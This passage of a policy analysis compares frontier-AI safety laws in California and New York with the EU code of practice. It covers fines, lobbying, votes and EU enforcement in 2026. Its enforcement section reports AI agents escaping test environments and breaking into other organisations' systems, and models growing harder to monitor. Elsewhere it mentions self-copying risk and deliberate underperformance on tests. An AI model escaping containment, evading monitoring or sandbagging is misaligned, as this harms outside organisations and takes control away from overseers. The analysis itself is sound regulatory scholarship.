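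In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a near-copy of SB 53. She and legislators compromised on a version that took most of California's text but kept some tougher terms, and she signed the original bill on 19 December. The chapter amendment that followed, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole June article with a new one. Its list of ten topics for the frontier AI framework follows SB 53 almost word for word. The amendment left the core transparency requirements largely intact, as Morrison Foerster's summary notes, but it dropped the June bill's ban on risky releases. It also dropped the rule on distilled models, which now count only if they exceed the compute threshold themselves.

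Hochul and the legislators did keep or add some terms that California lacks:

- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, where SB 53 asks how it "approaches" them.
- A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state office's agreement, where California lets it choose any reasonable schedule.
- The clock for reporting an incident starts once a developer has good reason to believe that one has happened, so it cannot wait for certainty.
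- A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

The last of these comes closest to a licence, but the office has no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day. New York's final text has no whistleblower protections, while California's protects some employees but no longer covers contractors.

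### The texts side by side

The table compares the three bills at their main stages. The July 2025 column includes the amendments that Wiener accepted in committee.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
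| Risky releases | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed if the framework permits | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the framework permits |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Must disclose whether it exists | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | Probably removed before passage | None |
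| Published safety document | Yes, redacted | Yes, in specific detail | Yes | Yes, redacted | Yes, in detail |
| Public report at each release | None | Results and reasoning | Summaries | None | Summaries |
| Risk from internal use | Use banned if the risk is unreasonable | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state | No separate reports | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
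| Who enforces the safety duties | Attorney general, who could also seek damages | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the state office can fine companies for missing filings |
| Who can update the law | Board could change which models it covers | Attorney general could change which developers it covers | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature | Legislature; the state office can add reporting rules |

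The right to sue changed less than the other provisions in the table. Each bill left enforcement of its safety duties to public officials rather than letting members of the public sue. The bills differed more in what the attorney general could win, which under SB 1047 included compensation, punitive damages and court orders, while SB 53 provides for a capped fine. New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations but preserves people's rights under other laws. Someone harmed by a model there could still sue the developer for negligence, and might use its published framework as evidence of what it had promised to do.

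### What the fines mean for a company

The largest fine for a first violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.0025 percent for one with $40 billion. The same shares of a $60,000 salary would be $120 and $1.50. The amended RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and a $3 million maximum for a repeat violation, which is 0.6 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.0075 percent of the larger one's.

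The fines that legislators dropped were larger, though still modest for the biggest companies. New York's original $10 million fine would have been 2 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.025 percent of the larger one's. SB 1047's fines grew with the cost of training. If the larger company had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, its first fine could have reached $100 million, which is 0.25 percent of its revenue and a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

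That comparison makes SB 1047 look stronger than it would have been in ordinary cases. Its percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that only failed to publish its safety protocol would not have faced them. SB 53's smaller fine applies to that failure even if no harm has occurred. Both states also set their maximums per violation, so fines for several failures could add up. Even so, $1 million is trivial next to the revenue a large developer might lose by delaying a release for a week. If the fines change such a company's behaviour, it is probably because the company wants to avoid an official finding that it broke its own safety rules.

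### How the dropped duties could return

California's legislators left few ways to restore the strict duties they dropped, which gives the incremental strategy little support. The Department of Technology advises each year on which models and developers the law covers, but it cannot use that advice to bring back audits or a limit on releases. The state's emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. SB 53 also blocks cities and counties, where stricter rules might have started, from regulating frontier models.

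New York kept more. Under S. 8828, the new office can require developers to report or publish additional information if it decides this would help safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to restore some of what California removed in September 2025, such as details of an outside evaluator's access. From 2028, the office's yearly report must also include any changes it recommends to the law. But the power is about information, so a rule forbidding a risky release would go well beyond it. An audit requirement might too, and both would probably need a new law. A later New York State Senate bill would add a section on third-party verification and apply the existing fines to large developers that fail to comply with it.

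## Votes, lobbying and the split among developers

California's legislators passed the strict bill, SB 1047, and the milder one, SB 53, by similar margins, so their votes alone can't explain why only SB 53 became law. Each bill returned to the Senate for a final vote because the Assembly had amended it. The table's figures for SB 1047 come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), and those for SB 53 come from the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

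| Floor vote | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate, final vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The official history gives the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 59–7, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also counts 59 votes in favour. Some accounts, including *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) by the law firm Fisher Phillips, give a provisional count of 45–7. The Senate's floor analysis, printed at 10.23 on the night of the vote, gave the same figure with a note that the roll call was not yet available. Members who missed the first count probably added their votes later that night.

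SB 53, the milder bill, got one vote fewer in the Senate than the stricter SB 1047 but eleven more in the Assembly. The Assembly votes could have mattered if Newsom had vetoed SB 53, because overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 53 had enough votes in both houses, while SB 1047 was six short in the Assembly. The legislature didn't try to override the SB 1047 veto in 2024, and FastDemocracy still lists it as awaiting consideration, but California's legislature almost never overrides a governor.

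The Senate's unanimous vote in May 2025 is weak evidence of support for safety rules, because SB 53 then contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. All ten Republican senators voted for that version. Eight senators voted against the final bill in September, and at least five of them must have voted for the May version, since only three senators missed that vote. The disclosure duties therefore reduced support for the bill, but not nearly enough to stop it.

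The original RAISE Act, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, passed New York's legislature by wide margins in June 2025. Legislators in both states were willing to vote for more than their governors would sign. They may have been less committed to these measures than their votes suggest, because a legislator can support a strict bill at little risk while expecting the governor to veto it or negotiate it down.

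### Who campaigned over SB 53

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they propose it, help draft it and organise support. SB 53 had three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; Encode, an AI policy group that began as a youth movement; and the Secure AI Project, which works on rules for developers of advanced AI.

Support for the bill grew quickly. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee's analysis for the first hearing, in March 2025, listed twelve supporters, most of them AI research or policy groups, and no opponents. By 9 September, the Senate's floor analysis listed nearly fifty supporters, including the California Democratic Party, the state's main labour federation, the children's media group Common Sense Media, and the University of California, which might host the computing cluster. Eight business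 groups opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance, and the technology associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

The timing suggests that business groups objected to the disclosure and reporting duties added in July, since nobody had registered opposition to the whistleblower protections in March. The wider coalition may also help pass later laws, as incrementalists hope. But it formed while SB 53 was still a bill, so the law didn't cause it.

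The Senate's analysts drew the arguments against the bill from the Chamber of Progress, another technology association. The group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that developers would have to plan for speculative misuse, and that published reports might reveal business secrets or help attackers find weaknesses. It also wanted the law to cover models based on their capabilities and uses rather than their computing cost.

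These official lists and letters do not reliably show who still opposed the bill when it reached Newsom. Two of the letters were evidently about earlier drafts. In one, the Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the September text did not contain. In the other, the sponsors praised the attorney general's power to update the law, though legislators had just removed that power. The Chamber of Progress is also missing from the list of opponents, though the analysis quotes its objections at length.

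### How the developers divided

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In a letter to Senator Wiener that August, OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the risks of frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, also campaigned against the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom, an unusual step for a state bill, and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site in 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thought federal regulation would be better.

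Anthropic negotiated instead, offering in July 2024 to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it. Among other changes, it asked him to drop a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener removed the agency on 15 August, along with a penalty for perjury, in amendments that Bustamante attributes to industry advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. One leading developer was therefore willing to accept a bill that included a duty of care and yearly audits.

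Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, less than a week after legislators removed the bill's audit requirement. It argued that, without the law, competition might push developers to disclose less about safety. The endorsement is consistent with both concern about risk and a commercial interest in having rivals bound by the law.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI formally opposed SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to harmonise its rules with federal and international ones, and proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto, but the proposal would have weakened the bill considerably. A developer that had signed the EU code could have satisfied California without a separate duty to the state's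 public or its attorney general. The signed law grants a small part of what OpenAI asked for, since the state's emergency office may accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting.

The Senate analysis lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as neither supporters nor opponents of SB 53. Microsoft belongs to the Business Software Alliance, and Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Both associations opposed the bill. A company can let its trade association fight a bill while avoiding a public position, so their absence from the analysis doesn't show that they accepted SB 53. Meta's silence is especially weak evidence of consent because it had refused to sign the European code that July.

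Lobbying clearly affected the bill's text. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, and the Assembly committee attributed the final narrowing to opponents' concerns in its September analysis. It is much harder to tell which company obtained which change, because a trade association's letter combines the wishes of many members, and the most effective requests may never have been written down.

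### How Hochul and the sponsors settled the RAISE Act

In New York, the hardest bargaining came after the legislature voted. Governor Hochul treated her near-copy of SB 53 as her best offer, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, would not weaken it that much, and the talks appeared to stall.

The final deal restored some tougher terms, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and a threshold based on computing costs. That threshold would have covered developers that raise billions from investors but earn little revenue, as well as Chinese companies with lower revenues. Gounardes said that legislators had fought back against technology and venture capital firms trying to write their own safety laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of the deal while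 asking for a federal standard.

Bores claimed that the agreement "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", as some in the industry had said it was. He was right in a narrow sense, because a second state had agreed to somewhat tougher rules within three months of the first. Yet the result was much closer to SB 53 than to the bill that New York's legislators had passed in June. California's law gave Hochul an alternative that a Democratic governor had already signed and that the largest developers would have to follow from January 2026. Without it, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act or signed something stronger. The negotiation is therefore evidence that a weak first law makes a second law easier to pass but also brings its requirements closer to those of the first.

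### The money behind the two sides

The disagreement among developers soon moved into election campaigns. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's funders include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

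The two sides opposed each other in the Manhattan Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. The RAISE Act had angered Leading the Future's backers, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The committee entered the race in November 2025, when Hochul had not yet signed the Act. As of June 2026, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. The table gives Transformer's figures for the race.

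| Committee | Backers | Spending | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Perplexity and others | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Part of the Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly | More than $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | $3.3 million | For Bores |
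| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to the effective altruism and AI safety movements | $2.5 million | For Bores |

Brown and colleagues described the committees that supported Bores as partly funded by Anthropic, whereas Transformer called the funding indirect and reported that Anthropic's own donations could not be used to influence elections. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

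Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher won about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 34, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary usually decides who represents it. Lasher, a former director of policy for Governor Hochul, had her support and that of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

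The result does not show what voters thought of AI regulation. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for the outside money supporting him. Voters could reject him for either reason without having any view on the RAISE Act. Lasher also promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had shown an interest in the race.

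It is also unclear whether the attacks worked. On Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes, Bores's chance of winning was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's rose from 61 to 68 percent over the same period. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April and by four points or less in polls in May. The attacks brought him national press coverage and more than $19 million from sympathetic committees, so they may have helped him as much as they hurt him. He lost even though that support was more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

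Leading the Future appears to have wanted mainly to warn other politicians. It seems to have copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who lost. Bores said the spending would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. Whether it does depends on whether they conclude that writing an AI safety law brings millions of dollars in attack advertising or even more money in support. Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress is a second case. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support, according to Mission Local.

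The most encouraging development for the incremental strategy is that supporters of regulation now have a wealthy ally within the industry, Anthropic. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure laws tended to improve when some of the companies subject to them benefited. But SB 53 did not create Anthropic's support, because the company had leaned towards the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. The RAISE Act, however, did help to mobilise an opponent.

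### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 for at least one of four plausible reasons, though there may be others, and each implies something different for the next bill. If he signed it because it required less than SB 1047, he or a similar governor would probably veto another strict bill, as the ceiling reading predicts. If he signed it because companies already did most of what it required, legislation may only ever require what companies already do voluntarily. If he signed it because his own experts' report gave him political cover, a stronger bill could succeed once such a report recommended one. If he signed it because Congress had not acted, the prospects for state law depend heavily on what the federal government does.

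One explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 was weaker. It dropped the duties that developers had most strongly resisted, and the California Assembly's committee staff called it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". Hochul's actions support this explanation, because she too refused a stricter bill and insisted on something close to SB 53. But the weaker content can't fully explain Newsom's decision. Two of his stated objections to SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, and he signed it even though eight business groups were still on record against it after the September amendments.

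**Duties that companies already met.** The sponsors of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This would explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill and why no frontier developer appeared on the official list of opponents. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which also required written safety protocols that several leading developers had already promised to adopt. They presumably objected to what it added, such as legal liability and outside audits. Removing those additions made SB 53 both weaker and closer to existing practice, so this explanation is very hard to separate from the first.

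The duty to report critical safety incidents partly distinguishes the idea that Newsom would sign only a description of current practice from the idea that he wanted a mild bill. Developers had no established practice of reporting these incidents to a state office, so the duty went beyond what they did voluntarily. Newsom's acceptance of it counts against the first idea but not the second, since the duty is narrow and imposes little burden.

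Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and by June 2025 he had a report from experts he had chosen himself. The report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's expanded bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It gave Newsom political cover to sign an AI bill after vetoing an earlier one, without appearing to reverse himself. That cover evidently didn't protect everything the report recommended. The report had called independent assessment of developers essential, but legislators removed the audits before Newsom could decide on them. In New York, Hochul signed a disclosure law without commissioning a report first, but she had California's law as cover.

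**The absence of federal law.** In his 2024 veto message, Newsom left room for state rules, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Congress had passed no such law in 2024 or by the time he signed SB 53 in 2025, so a change in what he expected from Washington is a likelier explanation for his reversal than the absence of a law alone. In the veto message, he had cited guidance that a federal AI safety institute was then developing. By early 2025, Wiener's office was accusing the new administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI, according to the Senate committee's analysis. When SB 53 reached Newsom that September, some in Congress were again trying to block state AI laws, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). Hochul also cited federal inaction when she announced her deal, writing that the federal government did not care about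 protecting people from AI and that she did.

All four conditions changed between September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and September 2025, when he signed SB 53. The bill became milder and closer to what companies already did, the experts published their report, and the federal government retreated. Any of these changes, or a combination, could explain why he decided differently, and the two decisions don't show which was necessary. New York isn't an independent test, because Hochul already had California's law to refer to when she negotiated her state's version. Newsom's own explanations don't settle the question either. His spokesperson told Mission Local in 2026 that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but she was defending his veto of SB 1047 at the time.

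The July version of SB 53 could have provided a much better test. It included yearly audits from 2030, and Newsom would have considered it with the same report and the same situation in Washington. A veto would have suggested that he objected to stronger content whatever the circumstances, while a signature would have shown that he could accept outside checks once the politics had changed. Legislators removed the audits in early September, so he never had to make that choice. They may have expected a veto or accepted the opponents' arguments, and the votes don't show which. California will have a new governor in January 2027, and sending that governor an audit bill would at least show whether the limit in 2025 was particular to Newsom.

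## The European code as a comparison case

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must normally let independent outsiders test their most advanced models, which SB 53 doesn't require. Writing the code was easier than passing SB 53 because the AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The experts who drafted the code only had to explain how a company could meet that duty, while California's legislators had to create a new one that the governor would sign.

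### What signing changes

The code helps providers comply with two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. It requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which by default are those above the 10^25 threshold. These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

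Both articles apply whether or not a company signs the code. A company that doesn't sign must persuade the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that its own method of complying is good enough. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but its opening section states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

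The code probably influences non-signers too. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

### From framework to release

The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments, which take a developer from general policy to a decision about a particular model. A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, the counterpart of SB 53's frontier AI framework. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. SB 53 doesn't require such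 an estimate. The European framework must also be "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice. SB 53 sets no such standard, so a company whose framework fell well behind its rivals' could comply with SB 53 but fail the code.

The developer then identifies the risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, such as using personalised persuasion to distort an election. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. SB 53's list is shorter and covers only harms above a threshold of casualties or damage. The European definition of cyber offence includes making large attacks easier for human criminals, a harm that legislators cut from SB 53 in the bill's final weeks.

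To analyse each risk, the developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of a realistic attacker, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. SB 53 doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be.

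The code differs most from SB 53 on the decision to develop, release or use a model. A signatory may do so only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable under its own written criteria, with a safety margin for error. If they aren't acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In the earlier example of a model that helps novices with a dangerous pathogen, SB 53 lets the developer release the model if its framework permits. Under the code, the developer would also have to give the AI Office a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, which the office could dispute. SB 1047's standard of care would have gone further than the code.

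Two commitments cover the safeguards, one on the model's behaviour and one on security. The security measures must at least withstand insiders and a capable outside attacker, which the chapter describes as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models, so a developer must put its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to an outside system. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers choose their own security measures and describe them.

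The company sends the AI Office a model report before release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith. The report contains the reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Officials can use the samples to check whether a test measured what the company claims, which they could not do from the summaries that SB 53 requires.

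The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators. However, the code doesn't include the yearly compliance audit that California dropped, in which an auditor would check whether a company is keeping its promises rather than test its model.

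SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the European code. Signatories of the code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office should learn much more about a model than California's officials do, but the code alone could leave the European public knowing less than Californians. In practice, Europeans can also read whatever the same companies publish for California.

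### How the experts drafted it

The Commission appointed the chairs of the drafting groups about nine months before publication, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The chairs took comments from companies, civil society and independent experts over several rounds. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written feedback by 15 January 2025. In March, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described its changes as refinements that kept the code's objectives, and promised to use further feedback from a survey and workshops with providers. Developers therefore had a way to reach the drafters that the general public lacked.

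In California, committee staff recorded how and why SB 53 was narrowed. The European code's chairs wrote only of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, so it is harder to trace which side won on each point. Some exceptions in the final text clearly suit developers, such as the one for companies that can't find an evaluator. That exception could be a concession to industry, or it could equally reflect a real shortage of evaluators, like the shortage of auditors in California.

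Europe passed its statute before it settled the details, but some of those details were already company policy before anyone wrote the code. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading developers had already adopted or promised voluntarily. That the two could be compared suggests that the drafters and the companies were working with similar tools, including written frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities.

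The chairs also worried that the chapter, which they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, would apply to too many companies. By some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, so the chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold or use other criteria. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years.

### Which developers signed

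The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The table shows where the main frontier developers stood.

| Developer | Position on the code | How it must show compliance on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | By following the Safety and Security chapter |
| xAI | Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | By following that chapter |
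| Meta | Did not sign | By other means |

DeepSeek is not on the list either. The list had 28 names in April 2026, but the eight that later disappeared were small organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, not frontier developers.

Google and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047, but a year later they signed a code under which they must hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable and must normally bring in outside evaluators. Defeating SB 1047 had freed them from its duties, but the AI Act's duties applied whether or not they signed the code, and signing gave them more certainty about how to meet those duties. Their signatures show that some developers will accept detailed rules once a binding law exists, although Meta still refused to sign. They are little evidence of whether developers would support such a law beforehand.

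### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. That year ended on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

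The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the security of models, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI systems, as Mondaq describes them, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The companies that received the first set answered it, so its legal status made little practical difference.

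By then the Commission had a more urgent concern, because during the summer AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

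Reports in October made it sound as though a formal case had begun. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), said that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The dispute is understandable because the agents escaped during testing, and much of the Act concerns products that companies put on the market. The code gives the Commission a better argument against signatories, who have promised to manage systemic risk during development as well.

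But in November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, still described investigations as a possible later step, so the October reports probably referred to information gathering. She told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

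Virkkunen's account is mixed evidence that reporting duties keep a government informed. The companies had reported incidents, and the Commission used its legal powers to ask for more. Yet she admitted that it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and even a strict reporting duty can't make a company report what it doesn't know.

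Some supporters of the Act think the Commission still depends too much on what companies tell it. Martino Lena argues that providers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators can compare them. Uuk describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers that makes a similar complaint about self-declarations. It urges the EU to verify companies' claims about computing and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. All the enforcement steps reported between August and November 2026 were requests for information or public warnings, so the stronger powers remained untested.

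### The AI Office's capacity and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, the code's chairs warned that the AI Office needed many more people. They praised its early technical hires but called for its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for 200 in all to implement the Act. They contrasted the Commission's recruitment with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading developers by recruiting quickly and paying far more than usual government salaries, even though it had no regulation to enforce.

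By August 2026 the Commission had a new Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can help officials interpret a model report, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who test models every day. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models before it had all the means to do so. In September it was still building secure environments in which to run its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

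The office may have improved at following the technology. In 2025 the chairs complained that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended a dedicated unit. In November 2026, according to Uuk, the office presented a survey of recent capabilities, incidents and progress in automating AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. Someone was evidently doing this work by then, though not necessarily in a dedicated unit.

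The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Enforcement against general-purpose models began on time, but the Omnibus shows that legislators can delay, weaken or add to a broad statute after passing it.

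### What the European case adds

The European record supports one part of the incremental strategy. The EU started with broad duties, had experts work out the details, gave companies a year to adjust and then began enforcing the rules while still building the office responsible. Its legislators acted before they had a complete set of technical standards or a fully staffed regulator. If they had waited for either, the Commission would have had no legal power to question OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

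The AI Act had binding duties and large fines from the beginning, and the later steps put them into practice, so it is not an example of a weak law growing into a strong one. California and New York would have to add such duties through new legislation or, in New York's case, perhaps partly through rules. Europe's experience can't show that legislators will do that. It also can't show whether a modest bill passes where a strict one fails, because the EU's institutions did not reject a stricter AI Act and then adopt a disclosure law in its place.

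The two approaches also differ in speed. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 26 months later. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. A state can get some information sooner with a narrow disclosure law, but it will have far less power to act on it.

European rules could still affect what American legislatures do next. Developers already cite them in American negotiations, as OpenAI did when it asked California to accept a signature on the EU code. The code could also help supporters of stricter laws. If its requirement for outside evaluators leads more firms to train staff and offer evaluations, California's legislators will find it harder to reject mandatory outside checks by arguing that nobody is qualified to do them.

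## What companies have published under the laws

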